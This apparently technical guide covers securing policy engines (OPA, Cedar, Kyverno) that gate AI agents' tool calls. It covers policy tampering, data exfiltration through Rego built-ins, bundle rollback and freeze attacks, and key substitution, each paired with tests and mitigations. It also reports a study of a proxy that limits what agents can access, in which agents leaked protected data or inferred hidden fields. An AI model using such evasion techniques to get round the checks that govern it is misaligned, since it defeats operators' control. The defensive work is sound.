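The effect of adding an exception depends on how the policy engine combines verdicts. In Cedar, a forbid overrides any number of permits, so an attacker who wants to lift a prohibition has to alter the forbid rule itself. The MCP server that r33drichards documents runs a chain of policy checks and lets the operator choose how to combine their results. By default, every check must allow a call. In "any" mode, one approval is enough, so a single permissive check overrides every denial.

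Changing "all" to "any" is a one-word edit to a configuration file, and reviewers who look only at rules would miss it. Deleting every check from the chain is worse because an empty chain allows everything, which may surprise a team whose individual rules all deny by default. An operator can test this by starting a staging copy with an empty chain and making a call. The call will succeed on this server, so the operator needs a separate check that prevents the server from starting without policies.

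### Policy code that sends data out

Some policy languages can do more than compare values. OPA's language, Rego, has built-in functions that contact other machines. *The Dark Side of Domain-Specific Languages* (2024), by the security company Tenable, describes how an attacker could use them. In its scenario, OPA regularly fetches its policies from a storage bucket, and the attacker has a stolen key that needs only write access to that bucket. The attacker uploads a policy, OPA fetches it at the next update, and the policy's code runs when an application next requests a decision.

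Liam Galvin, a software engineer, had already shown that a policy could use the function `opa.runtime` to read environment variables, which often hold passwords, and `http.send` to send them out. Tenable found that blocking one of these functions would not be enough.

Using only `http.send`, Tenable's policy obtained cloud credentials from the AWS metadata service and sent them to an outside server. The metadata service is an internal address where a cloud machine looks up the credentials for its own role. A policy without `http.send` could still leak data through `net.lookup_ip_addr`, which finds the network address for a domain name. Tenable put a secret into a name under a domain it controlled, and the lookup delivered the secret to Tenable's server.

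The secret in the second test was an access key in the input sent to OPA for evaluation. On an agent platform, that input contains the arguments of tool calls, so customers' details could leak the same way. The malicious policy could still return the right decisions, so tests of those decisions would pass. Tenable found that most common scanners missed most of these techniques.

The main restriction is OPA's capabilities file, which lists the built-in functions that policies may use. Its `allow_net` setting limits which hosts `http.send` may contact and which names `net.lookup_ip_addr` may look up. According to Open Policy Agent's *Operations*, a file without that setting allows every host, so a team that removes a few functions but forgets the setting may still leak data.

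The running decision service needs the restriction too. Open Policy Agent lists the `check` and `build` commands as supporting it, but the attacker in Tenable's scenario writes to the bucket after the build, so a check at that stage would miss the malicious policy. Operators can test the restriction by giving a test decision service a policy that looks up a harmless domain. The service should reject the policy, and no lookup should appear in the network logs.

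Tenable also recommends verifying the integrity of policies, giving OPA's cloud role as few permissions as possible and limiting the machine's network access. These measures still offer protection if the capabilities check fails, as a related OPA safeguard did in 2022 when a researcher bypassed it.

Open Policy Agent's *HTTP* describes `http.send` as one of several ways to load external data, so a blanket ban breaks any rule that uses it to look up an order's owner at decision time. The platform then has to put that fact in the bundle, where it may be out of date, or have the gateway send it with each query. A ban is probably still worthwhile for the example platform. The public Rego Playground, where anyone can try out policies, already disables the function for security reasons, according to Open Policy Agent's *rego_type_error*.

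Kyverno, a policy engine for the container platform Kubernetes, has had a similar problem. Its policies can look up facts by calling the Kubernetes API, and Nirmata's *Kyverno security advisory* (2026) explains that Kyverno made these calls with its own account. A user who could write policies for one namespace, a walled-off part of a cluster, could therefore reach other namespaces. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-22039* adds that the flaw could let such a user create policies for the whole cluster. OSV's *CVE-2026-22039* (2026) rates its severity 9.9 out of 10 and lists versions 1.15.3 and 1.16.3 as the fixes.

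The first patch validated the path of the interface call but missed the same flaw in the feature for loading configuration data, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-41068* (2026). A third flaw sent Kyverno's access token to any outside address named in a cluster-wide policy. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41323* (2026), a stolen token could lead to full compromise of the cluster. OSV's *CVE-2026-41323* (2026) lists the fixed versions as 1.16.4, 1.17.2-rc1 and 1.18.0-rc1.

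The malicious tenant from the list of attackers could exploit the first two flaws, since tenants are supposed to write policies. A platform that accepts tenants' policies should evaluate them with the tenant's rights. A tester can check this by writing a policy as one tenant that tries to read another tenant's settings, and confirming that the engine refuses.

Attackers can also target the people who review policies. Tenable's *OPA SMB Force-Authentication* describes a flaw in OPA on Windows that leaked a hash of the user's login credentials when OPA loaded a policy from an attacker's network share. OPA version 0.68.0 fixes the flaw.

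### Review, ownership and tests of refusals

If every rule change needs a second person's approval, a lone insider can't raise the refund limit unnoticed. The system has to enforce this requirement, because convention won't stop an attacker. Narkar reported in 2019 that changes to OPA's own source code needed approval from a core member, but that only convention forbade pushing straight to the main branch. To test the control, an author should try to approve their own change and then try to push it without approval. Both attempts should fail.

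Review takes time, and people who approve dozens of routine changes may stop reading them. Millstone and colleagues see the same danger when people approve individual agent calls, and suggest reviewing the policy itself when the number of requests rises. An emergency route that postpones review reduces the delay, but it also adds another interface through which changes can take effect before anyone reviews them.

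Rules and data can have different owners. In that case, the manager who maintains the refunds group can add Dana, but only the policy team can raise the $500 limit, and that team can't change the group. Either can still do harm alone, so membership of the refunds group needs its own approval.

Approving every group change would be impractical in a company where people join, leave and change jobs all the time. A team can instead search the policy store for groups that appear in rules about money or personal data, and require approval only for changes to those. To test this, the team can add a dummy account to the refunds group without approval and check that the account never reaches a bundle, as it should not.

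Tests of refusals are cheap and catch many mistakes. For the refund rule, the decision service should refuse each of these calls:

- a refund of $100 by someone outside the group
- a refund of exactly $500 by a member
- a refund of $100 by someone who left the group yesterday
- a refund of $499 for each of 100 items

The last test is included because it fails with the three-line rule. These tests must run against the finished bundle with the real policy data, because a test that uses an invented group will pass even if Dana is in the real one. A test that names Dana will still pass if the attacker adds Eli instead, so the team should also compare the full membership list with the approved one.

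### What Cedar's analysis can prove

Sample calls can miss a loophole that nobody thought to try. Cedar's analysis tools instead use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, to check whether any possible request breaks a stated property. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source version that compares two policy sets and classifies the new one as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable (each set allows something the other refuses).

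In AWS's example, a photo-sharing app lets owners see all their own photos and lets everyone see public image files. A developer splits this rule into three simpler ones, including a general ban on viewing private photos. Although the two versions look equivalent, the tool reports the new one as less permissive because owners can no longer see their own private photos. After the developer moves the privacy condition into the rule for image files, the tool reports the versions as equivalent.

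Torlak's SymCert provides proofs that five such analyses are sound, meaning that they don't miss a violation, and complete, meaning that every violation they report is real. The proofs assume that the solver works correctly and that the data is well formed, with no missing records and no group that contains itself. They cover a model of the analyses written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. AWS runs a separate version in production and compares it with the model every day on random tests, which provide good evidence, but not proof, that the two agree.

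Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. A demonstration tool ran all its queries on each of eight example applications in about seven seconds or less. It found likely authoring mistakes in three of them, such as a rule that had no effect because another rule already covered it.

No analysis can determine whether finance asked for a $50,000 limit, but a team can record some of that intent by writing the approved limit as a separate reference policy, "refunds under $500 by members of the refunds group". One of the five checks tests whether one policy set allows everything that another allows, so the team can use it to confirm that the reference policy allows every refund the new rules permit. If an attacker raises the limit in the working rule to $50,000, the check fails and produces an example, such as a $600 refund. This works only if the attacker can't also edit the reference policy, so that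 policy needs a different owner.

The analysis doesn't detect Dana's addition to the group. It covers all data that fits the schema, including every possible membership list, so its results stay true whoever joins. This is useful for checking rules, but a comparison before and after Dana joins will show the rules as equivalent. The analysis also doesn't cover what a tool does with an argument the rules ignore, such as the quantity in the refund call.

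### A ceiling that agents' policies cannot raise

Reviewing every agent's policy thoroughly would be hard on a platform with hundreds of agents. The design by Millstone and colleagues reduces the problem because each agent's own policy can only narrow what the data owner's policy permits. The proxy refuses any call without a matching permit in the owner's policy, whatever the agent's policy allows.

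For each call, the proxy combines the two policies by taking the stricter result at every stage. The possible verdicts are deny, hold for approval and permit, in order of strictness. The proxy also applies both policies' filters, uses the lower limit on the number of records, and returns only the fields that both policies allow. If T(X) stands for everything that a set of policies X allows, the central guarantee is:

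T(owner and agent policies together) ⊆ T(owner policy alone)

The tool rejects any call that the proxy's credential doesn't cover, even if a policy allows it.

Suppose a support agent on the example platform lists orders, and an attacker manages to delete the agent's policy:

| | Owner policy | Agent policy | Combined | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | All | Support team's only | Support team's only | All |
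| Records per call | 500 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Fields | Number, date, status, total, address | Number, status, total, card details | Number, status, total | Number, date, status, total, address |

The card details stay out of reach because the owner never allowed access to them. The attack still does damage, since the agent can now see addresses and orders that don't concern it. The limits also apply to each call separately, so at 2 calls a second the agent could retrieve as many as 60,000 records a minute, up from 12,000. An owner should therefore set a ceiling that would be tolerable if every agent reached it.

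Raising the ceiling in the owner policy affects only agents that have no lower limit of their own. Suppose the owner policy allows refunds under $500 and the support agent's own policy allows refunds under $50. If an attacker raises the support agent's limit to $50,000, its refunds stay under $500 because the owner policy still applies. If the attacker raises the owner's limit to $50,000 instead, the support agent's refunds stay under $50, but a returns agent with no refund limit of its own can now pay out almost $50,000 per call. A credential that allows at most $1,000 per refund would cap each of those payouts at $1,000.

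Owner policies need the strictest review, and Millstone and colleagues want only designated data stewards to set them. Agents' policies can have a lighter process but still need review, because narrowing what an agent can see can also be an attack. For example, someone who hides certain orders from a fraud-checking agent could make it report that nothing is wrong. Millstone and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may mistake a filtered view for a complete one.

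The proofs of the guarantee depend on five groups of conditions, including bound identities, no route around the proxy and policies that stay fixed during the comparison. One of the less obvious conditions is that the proxy must apply its filter to the whole query or refuse the query. If an agent asks for orders that are "late or from the north" and the proxy simply appends "and handled by the support team", the filter may apply only to the northern orders and let every late order through.

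Cedar's analysis can check the permit and forbid rules in this design, but it doesn't interpret the annotations where Millstone and colleagues keep the instructions for filtering and masking. Two policies can therefore be equivalent in the analysis even though one reveals an extra field, so reviewers have to compare the annotations separately.

### How the ceiling design performed

The evaluation used 71 tasks in 35 groups of related scenarios, with mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow. The agents were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Each task was run three times for each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials. In the main comparison, agents had six data-handling rules in their prompt and ran with or without the proxy.

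| Outcome | No rules in prompt | Rules in prompt | Rules and proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any leak or forbidden action | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Forbidden action completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Agent did what it was asked | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Agent did the allowed work safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules in the prompt mostly changed what agents revealed in their answers, where exact disclosures fell from 27.5% to 3.7%. The model had often already seen the data by the time it answered, and having a second model review each answer had the same weakness. In the review test, which used only Sonnet, 58.6% of trials still had a leak or a forbidden action.

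Some groups contained many more tasks than others, so Millstone and colleagues also calculated the effect with each group weighted equally. By this better estimate, the proxy still had a large effect, reducing failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9). In 20 tasks where another model kept adapting its attack to the agent's replies, 173 of 231 runs failed without the proxy and 2 of 227 failed with it.

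The drop in completed tasks is harder to interpret. Millstone and colleagues built the tasks so that policy would usually intervene. They expected only five of the 71 to pass through unchanged, so the results can't show how often the proxy would obstruct ordinary work. Language models also judged whether the agents had done their tasks, and no human checked those judgements.

The query condition mattered in practice. The mock systems mishandled the combined filters in 116 trials of the main comparison, and in 65 of those they returned a broader set of records than they should have. Excluding all 116 trials changed the estimated reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points.

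Agents could also infer some protected facts despite the proxy. In four trials, an agent worked out a hidden email address from a visible name and the company's usual address format. In another, an agent searched on the hidden field and learned its contents from the number of matching records.

None of these trials involved a tampered policy, so the 0.2% figure is not evidence about attacks on policy authors. The evidence for the ceiling comes from the proofs and from tests of the code. Millstone and colleagues injected faults into individual stages of the proxy, and their tests caught all 20 that changed its behaviour. A team that adopts the design can run a simpler test by replacing one agent's policy with one that permits everything, then repeating calls that the owner policy forbids. Those calls should all still fail.

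## How policies reach the decision services, and how to reject forged or outdated ones

After reviewers approve a change to the refund rule, the new version has to reach 30 decision services. An attacker on that route could alter the policy bundle, withhold it or replace it with an older one. OPA can detect alteration by checking a signature on each bundle. Detecting old or withheld bundles requires a version counter and an expiry date, which OPA's standard check appears to lack.

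### How OPA fetches and activates a bundle

Suppose the example platform's decision services run OPA. Each bundle is then a compressed archive. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, a decision service gets a new one as follows:

1. The service polls the bundle server, which means asking for the bundle at intervals. The default interval is 60 to 120 seconds, according to Open Policy Agent's *Configuration*, but the example platform never waits more than 20.
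2. Each request includes the ETag of the last bundle that the service activated. An ETag is a label that a web server attaches to one version of a file.
3. If the bundle hasn't changed, the server replies "304 Not Modified" and sends no file. Otherwise it sends the new bundle.
4. The service verifies the signature, if its configuration requires one.
5. The service activates the bundle by erasing its old rules and data and loading the new ones, without a restart.
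6. If the operator has turned on persistence, the service saves a copy to disk.

If verification or activation fails, the service keeps its existing bundle and reports the error. A server can also use long polling, which holds a request open until the server has an update or a time limit passes. Permission withdrawals then reach the services sooner, but the services' checks stay the same.

Anyone who can write to the bundle server can try to replace the bundle. Open Policy Agent's example permissions for Amazon's S3 storage let a decision service upload bundles as well as download them. According to a note beside the example, the upload permission is for testing, and a production service needs only the download permission. If a team copied the example into production without requiring signatures, an attacker who compromised one decision service could rewrite the rules for all 30.

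Specifying a version in the bundle's address doesn't prevent someone from replacing the bundle either. Open Policy Agent (OPA) can download bundles from a container registry, and its example requests the one tagged 1.0.0. If someone moves that tag to a different bundle, OPA downloads and activates that bundle instead.

A bundle can contain a manifest, a file with details such as the bundle's revision and roots. The revision identifies the bundle's version and is often a Git commit hash. The roots are the parts of OPA's rules and data that the bundle owns. A bundle with the root `refunds` replaces only what is under that name, and a bundle that declares no roots owns everything.

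OPA rejects a bundle whose contents fall outside its declared roots. This prevents accidents but is weak protection against a malicious tenant, because whoever writes the bundle also declares its roots and could claim another tenant's. The build pipeline should compare each tenant's roots with an approved list before it requests a signature. A tester can check this by submitting one tenant's bundle with another tenant's root declared, which should make the build fail.

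### What OPA checks in a signature

A signed bundle contains an extra file, `.signatures.json`. This file holds a list of the bundle's other files, with a hash of each, and a digital signature over the list. The private key that produces the signature stays with the signing service. Each decision service has the matching public key in its configuration and makes three checks:

1. The signature on the list is valid under the public key.
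2. The list names exactly the files that are in the bundle.
3. The hash of each file matches the one on the list.

These checks stop an attacker from changing $500 to $50,000, adding a file or removing one that contains a prohibition. Whether OPA makes them depends on both the bundle and the configuration:

| Bundle has a signatures file | Service configured to verify | Does OPA verify? | Result |
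|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | OPA activates the bundle |
| No | Yes | Yes | Verification fails |
| Yes | No | Yes | Verification fails |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on the three checks |

The first row is the dangerous case, because a service that isn't configured to verify signatures accepts any unsigned bundle. The behaviour in the second row stops an attacker from bypassing the check by deleting the signatures file.

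A team can end up in the first row by mistake. OPA's `--verification-key` option works only for bundles the service loads from its own disk. For downloaded bundles, the team must set the key and the signing requirement in the configuration file. Some commands skip verification, including `opa eval` and `opa test`, which teams mostly use before release. A successful test run therefore doesn't show that a bundle is genuine, and a production script that gets its decisions from `opa eval` has no signature protection.

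OPA accepts HMAC signatures, which use the same secret for signing and verifying, so every decision service would hold a secret that can forge bundles for the others. The default algorithm, RS256, avoids this problem because it signs with a private key and verifies with a public one.

Open Policy Agent's signing command hashes files with SHA-256, but the supported functions still include MD5 and SHA-1. Researchers have shown how to make two different files with the same hash under either of these. A malicious author could create a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, get the harmless one signed, and then replace it with the harmful one. The risk is minor because the attacker must help write the bundle and the pipeline must use the weak function. A build step that rejects MD5 and SHA-1 would remove it.

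### Saved copies and partial updates

With persistence on, a decision service that restarts while the bundle server is unreachable can load its last bundle from disk instead of starting with no policy. An older version of *plugin.go*, the source file that controls how OPA activates bundles, applies the same signing settings to saved bundles as to downloaded ones. In OPA 1.7.1, the function that loads saved bundles still accepts those settings, according to Open Policy Agent's *package bundle* (2025). An attacker who edits the saved file should therefore fail, but one who replaces it with an older signed bundle would probably succeed.

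The saved copy can also be out of date without any attack. In the older source code, if OPA can't save a new bundle, perhaps because the disk is full, it logs a warning, keeps the previous copy and continues running. If the service then restarts during an outage, it loads the old rules.

Delta bundles are a bigger gap because they don't support signing and OPA doesn't save them to disk. A delta bundle contains only changes to policy data, such as the removal of one name from a group. If a delta bundle removes Dana from the refunds group and the service then restarts during an outage, the service loads the last full bundle and Dana can issue refunds again.

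An attacker could do more damage with an empty delta bundle. According to the Open Policy Agent project, an empty list of changes deletes all the policy data in memory, which would include any list of suspended accounts.

According to the four-case table, a service that requires signatures should reject any delta bundle, because delta bundles have no signatures file. The documentation doesn't confirm this, so a team should send an unsigned delta bundle to a test service and check whether the data changes. If it does, anyone who controls the bundle server can edit the refunds group without the signing key. The example platform can avoid the problem by sending only full, signed bundles.

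### A valid signature doesn't show that a bundle is current

Suppose version 41 of the bundle let Dana issue refunds and version 42 withdraws that permission. The signature on version 41 is still valid. In a rollback attack, someone who kept a copy serves it again, and the decision services go back to the old rules.

By the steps that Open Policy Agent lists, OPA would accept version 41. The signed list can include the time of signing, but OPA doesn't use that time in verification. This conclusion is an inference from the documentation, and a version check could exist somewhere else in the software. The other available evidence points the same way:

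- Open Policy Agent's programming reference shows that the verification settings consist of keys, a key name, a scope and a list of excluded files, with no version or date.
- The signature that *OPA Istio KMS* decodes contains only a file name, its hash and the hash function.
- The older copy of *plugin.go* records a bundle's revision after activation but never compares it with the previous one. The comparison would be difficult anyway, because Git commit hashes have no order.

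With signature verification, a decision service would reject a malicious policy that the attacker in Tenable's scenario uploaded to the storage bucket. But the attacker could still upload last month's bundle, which would pass verification without the attacker needing the signing key because it is already signed.

In a freeze attack, an attacker keeps the services on version 41 by withholding version 42. Cutting the connection is enough, although OPA then reports failed downloads. An attacker who controls the server can avoid those reports by answering every request with "304 Not Modified". The older source code treats that reply as a successful request and clears earlier errors, so the service looks healthy.

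A monitoring system can detect a freeze attack, which keeps services on an outdated policy, by comparing the revision each service reports with the latest one in the policy store. These reports should travel by a separate route from the policies. In Open Policy Agent's example configuration, status reports go to the same server that supplies the policy bundles, so an attacker who controlled that server could hide the freeze.

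Signing bundles separately also doesn't ensure that their versions match. Suppose the rules and the policy data arrive in two bundles, and the rules specifically forbid Eli from issuing refunds. A new version of the rules drops this ban because the new data adds Eli to the list of suspended accounts. An attacker who delivers the new rules but withholds the new data leaves Eli with no ban, even though the new rules and the old data are both genuine.

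A signature doesn't necessarily show which environment a bundle is for. If one key signs bundles for both testing and production, an attacker could serve permissive test rules to the production services. OPA has an optional scope label to prevent this, and a scope in the signed list must exactly match the one in the service's configuration. Using separate keys for testing and production is simpler.

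### Whoever controls the configuration decides what counts as signed

The trusted key is itself a setting, so the engine configuration is the real root of trust. An attacker who can edit it has several ways to control which rules a decision service uses:

| Setting | What an attacker could do by changing it |
|---|---|
| `keys` | Add their own key and sign bundles with it |
| `signing` | Delete it, so that the service accepts unsigned bundles |
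| `exclude_files` | Exempt the refund rule or the list of refund staff from verification |
| Server address | Make the service download from the attacker's server |
| `allow_insecure_tls` | Make it easier to pose as the bundle server |
| Polling interval | Stretch 20 seconds to a week, with the same effect as a freeze |

Listing group membership data in `exclude_files` would let an attacker add Dana to the refunds group without invalidating the signature. A team might make this mistake to avoid re-signing data that changes often.

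These settings are often kept in ordinary deployment configuration. OSDU, an open-source data platform for the energy industry, documents a deployment that keeps OPA's bundle address and polling times in a Kubernetes config map, a stored settings file that administrators can edit. NVIDIA's *Configuration Reference* describes an AI platform where an environment variable can override the address of the decision service. An attacker who changed that variable could send every query to a service that approves every request, and signing the bundles would not prevent this.

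OPA can also download its own configuration through a feature called discovery. A service starts with a small boot configuration, fetches a discovery bundle and builds its remaining settings from it. Open Policy Agent's *Discovery* recommends signing discovery bundles because they include the keys that verify all the other bundles, but OPA doesn't enforce this. A service can therefore accept an unsigned discovery bundle even when that bundle requires signatures on all the others. An attacker who replaces the discovery bundle can substitute their own key, and the service will then verify the attacker's bundles and report success.

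The key that verifies the discovery bundle must be in the boot configuration, and discovery can't change it. The boot configuration generally takes precedence if it conflicts with the discovered one. A team can therefore put the signing requirement and the keys in the boot file, make the file read-only and let very few accounts replace it. Signing the discovery bundle is still worthwhile, but its signature goes through the same three checks as any other, so an attacker could probably replay an old discovery bundle that contains a retired key.

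### How The Update Framework detects old and withheld files

The Update Framework (TUF) is an open specification for protecting software updates from an attacker who controls the network or a download server. It can deliver any kind of file, including a policy bundle. TUF divides the signing between four roles, each with its own keys and its own signed file:

| Role | What its file contains | What it mainly stops |
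|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys to trust for every role | Forgery with a retired key |
| Targets | The size and hash of each bundle | Forged, altered or oversized bundles |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Mixed versions |
| Timestamp | The version of the current snapshot file, usually with its hash | Freeze attacks |

Every file also has a version number, which stops rollback, and an expiry date. Each role can require several signatures. If the root role requires two signatures from a set of three keys, an attacker who steals one key can't change which keys the services trust.

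When a service looks for an update, it works through the files in order:

1. It notes the time and checks for a newer root file, which needs signatures from both the old and the new root keys.
2. It downloads the timestamp file. A lower version number than before means a possible rollback, and an expired file means a possible freeze. If the number is unchanged, there is nothing new to fetch.
3. It downloads the snapshot file and compares it with the timestamp file. No targets file may disappear from the list or return to a lower version.
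4. It downloads the targets file, whose version must match the snapshot.
5. It downloads the bundle, up to the listed size, and checks its hash.

In Eli's case, the snapshot file would list the new rules and the new data together. A service that couldn't get both would detect that something was missing and could keep its old pair, under which the ban still applies.

The timestamp file expires quickly, so an automated process has to keep signing new ones with a key on a machine that is always online. TUF allows this because the timestamp key can't be used to approve a bundle. A thief who had only that key could prolong a freeze until the snapshot file expired, but couldn't raise the refund limit.

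TUF's specification recommends keeping the other keys offline, which is awkward for policy data because it changes every day as staff join and leave. The targets role can delegate part of its authority, so a platform could keep the key for rules offline and give an online key authority over the data bundle only. Someone who stole the online key could add Dana to the refunds group but couldn't edit a rule. The snapshot key would also have to be online, since the snapshot changes whenever the data does.

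TUF's regular re-signing is easier to justify for access rules than for ordinary software, because an old version of the rules may still contain a permission that somebody has deliberately withdrawn. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls re-signing by far the most controversial part of TUF, because the threat it addresses is fairly narrow. That objection is reasonable for ordinary software, where an old version may or may not have an exploitable flaw.

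### One withdrawn permission under three designs

At 10:00, the platform publishes version 42 of the policy, which withdraws Dana's permission to issue refunds. An attacker on the network wants the decision services to keep using version 41. With properly configured encryption, the attacker could block traffic but not replay old files, so in this example the attacker has also taken over a proxy that the services trust.

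In the strongest of the three designs, each service stores the highest version it has activated. An automated process signs a timestamp file every two minutes, and each file is valid for 10 minutes. A service stops using its rules once its timestamp file has expired.

| Attacker's action | No signature | Signature alone | Signature, counter and expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alter version 42 to restore Dana's permission | Works | Fails | Fails |
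| Replay version 41 to a service running 42 | Works | Works, by OPA's listed steps | Fails, and the service reports a rollback |
| Block version 42 from a service running 41 | Works indefinitely | Works indefinitely | Works until 10:10 at the latest |
| Replay version 41 to a service that has lost its counter | Works | Works, by OPA's listed steps | Works until 10:10 at the latest |

A service loses its counter if it restarts without its old disk, as containers often do, and a newly added service starts without a counter. Expiry still protects both, because the last timestamp file for version 41 was signed no later than 10:00.

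In the remaining 10 minutes, an agent acting for Dana and making 2 calls a second could issue 1,200 refunds of $499 each, or $598,800 in all. Decisions cached at the gateway could extend this by up to a minute. If the decision service checked only the policy's signature, the agent could issue 172,800 refunds a day until someone noticed.

### What expiry costs

If the process that signs timestamp files fails, the newest file expires 8 to 10 minutes later. All 30 services then stop using their rules, and gateways that fail closed refuse every call. A 30-minute failure would block calls for 20 to 22 minutes, or 60,000 to 66,000 calls at the platform's usual rate.

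An attacker who can block updates can cause the same outage deliberately. With expiry, blocked updates cause a visible shutdown instead of leaving the decision service running unnoticed on an old policy. This is preferable for refunds, but perhaps not for looking up opening hours. A longer expiry period makes an outage less likely but can leave a withdrawn permission in effect for longer.

Expiry also depends on accurate clocks. A service whose clock is more than 10 minutes fast rejects every new file, and an attacker who can set the clock back can keep old rules in use past their expiry. TUF's specification lists incorrect clocks among its open questions.

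### Adding version and expiry checks to OPA

A team can run a TUF client beside each decision service and have it pass verified bundles to OPA through a small local web server. TUF's expiry check only stops an update, and the specification lets the application decide how to respond. The client therefore also has to make OPA stop using expired rules, for example by serving a signed bundle that denies every request. The client becomes part of the trusted computing base, and only OPA should be able to reach its web server.

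OPA also lets developers replace its signature check with their own code, which could test a version number and an expiry date. But each bundle specifies which verifier OPA should use, so a bundle from before the change would probably still go to the standard check. Signing new bundles with a new key and removing the old key from the configuration prevents OPA from accepting those old bundles.

Enforcing expiry alone takes less work. A bundle's signed manifest can contain extra details that rules can read. The pipeline could put an expiry time there, and the refund rule could refuse all refunds after that time while the rule for opening hours ignored it. But the pipeline would have to sign a whole new bundle every few minutes, using a key that is always online and can also approve rules. TUF avoids exposing such a key by using a separate one for timestamps.

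A version counter must still allow legitimate rollbacks. Styra, which sells management software for OPA, lets operators return to an earlier bundle with one button when a bad rule reaches production. On a platform with a counter, if version 42 is bad, the button should republish the contents of version 41 as version 43.

### Replacing a signing key

Teams replace signing keys on a schedule or because someone may have stolen one. With TUF, a new root file carries signatures from the old and new root keys. If the old file requires two signatures and the new one three, the new file needs at least two from the old keys and three from the new. A service that has been offline for several changes downloads and checks each root file in turn. If an attacker has stolen enough root keys to meet the threshold, the team has to replace them through a separate channel.

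OPA currently allows only one signature per bundle, so during a key change a pipeline can publish each version at two addresses, signed with the old key at one and the new key at the other. Administrators then move the services over one at a time, changing each service's bundle address and key together, and finally remove the old key from every configuration.

Removing the old key also stops replays of every bundle it signed. But a service's saved copy may still have the old signature, and the service would reject that copy if it restarted before downloading a new one. Administrators should confirm that each service has activated and saved a bundle with the new signature before they move the next service.

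An attacker who steals the signing key can forge bundles for each service until that service stops trusting the key, so the team should measure how long it takes to update all 30 services. The attacker could also publish a bundle numbered 1,000,000, and the services would reject the real version 43 as a rollback. In TUF, this is called a fast-forward attack, and clients recover by deleting their stored timestamp and snapshot files when the keys for those roles change.

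### Tests for the delivery route

A tester can run these tests on a spare decision service with its own bundle server. The expected results apply to the design with a counter and a 10-minute expiry.

| Test | What to do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Activate version 42, then serve version 41. Wipe the service's disk and serve version 41 again with its expired timestamp file. | The service rejects version 41 both times and raises an alert. |
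| Tampering | Offer a signed bundle with one digit changed, then with an extra file, a missing file, no signatures file and a signature from an unknown key. | The service keeps its old bundle and reports an error each time. |
| Withheld updates | Publish version 42 and cut the connection. Repeat with a server that always answers "304 Not Modified". | An alert appears in both cases, and no refund succeeds under version 41 after 10 minutes. |
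| Key rotation | Replace the key while one service is offline, then reconnect it. Offer a bundle signed with the old key, and an old discovery bundle. | The service accepts the new key and rejects both old bundles. |

Checks can fail because of ordinary faults as well as attacks. RuleHub's *OPA Bundle Artifact Format & Verification* lists local tampering and an outdated manifest as likely causes of a mismatched hash, and an incomplete write or corruption as likely causes of a mismatched size. The alert should therefore identify the failed check and the file involved.

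A service that runs OPA with signatures alone will probably pass the tampering test and fail the replay test. It will also keep allowing refunds under version 41 when the tester withholds version 42.

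## Attacks on the decision service itself

A decision service running a genuine, current bundle can still let a bad refund through. An attacker who targets the service itself has four options:

- change its rules or policy data through its own interface
- impersonate it, so that the gateway acts on the attacker's answers
- get it to judge a different call from the one the tool carries out
- exploit a flaw in its code

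Authentication helps against changed rules and impersonation. It does much less about mismatched calls, because those come from a legitimate gateway.

### Changing rules through the service's interface

When OPA runs as a server, it exposes several APIs over HTTP. The Data API evaluates a named rule and can read and write policy data. The Policy API manages rules, the Query API runs a query that the caller writes, and the Compile API evaluates a rule as far as the known facts allow.

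According to Open Policy Agent's *Security*, OPA doesn't authenticate callers or restrict their requests unless the operator turns those checks on. By default it listens only on `localhost`, the address a machine uses to connect to itself, so other machines can't reach it. If an operator opens OPA to the network without an authorization policy, anyone who can connect can manage its rules, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-46569* (2025) points out.

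On the example platform, an attacker with that access could try to raise the refund limit on one decision service, bypassing the policy store and the signing key. OPA may reject changes to rules in an active bundle, but a team should test this. Rules and data loaded another way are more exposed, and a new bundle won't repair them if they lie outside its roots.

Restricting the decision service to `localhost` protects it less on an agent platform than elsewhere, because agents often have a tool that fetches web pages. If that tool runs on the same machine as the decision service, a hijacked agent could use it to reach the service. A UNIX domain socket, which programs on one machine reach through a file, is safer because web-fetching tools don't usually connect to one and file permissions limit which accounts can.

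The Open Policy Agent (OPA) documentation describes a hardened configuration for services that load their rules from bundles. OPA runs under its own unprivileged account and listens on `localhost` with TLS or on a UNIX socket. A short authorization policy refuses everything except a POST request to `/`, which returns one default decision. Callers therefore can't choose another rule, read the list of refund staff or change anything. But they don't have to identify themselves, so any local program that can connect can request decisions and infer the rules from the answers.

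Partial versions of this setup leave gaps:

| What the operator did | Gap that remains |
|---|---|
| Turned on token authentication but not authorization | OPA extracts each token, but nothing checks it |
| Required client certificates but left a plain HTTP listener open | Requests on that listener have no identity, so the policy must reject them |
| Restricted addresses under `/v1/data` | The Query and Compile APIs can still evaluate any document |
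| Kept callers' permissions in policy data | Anyone who can edit that data can grant themselves access |
| Saved a new certificate to disk | OPA keeps using the old one until a restart, unless the operator set a refresh period |

The Query and Compile APIs can expose data that the authorization policy blocks elsewhere. For example, if the policy blocks the data address that holds the refunds group but lets a reporting tool run queries, the tool can still read the group by naming it in a query. Open Policy Agent recommends allowing these two APIs only where a caller needs them. A policy that allows queries should compare the whole query with an approved text, because a search for forbidden words would miss other ways of writing the same thing in Rego.

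An operator can test the setup by trying to read the refunds group through all three APIs and then trying to add a harmless rule. The operator should repeat this from the gateway's account, from another gateway and through an agent's web-fetching tool. Every attempt should fail, and the gateway's ordinary query should still work.

### Impersonating the decision service

An attacker without access to the rules could still get every request approved by making the gateway connect to an impostor that always answers "permit". The attacker could do this by changing an address in the gateway's settings or by running a malicious program that takes over OPA's port during a restart.

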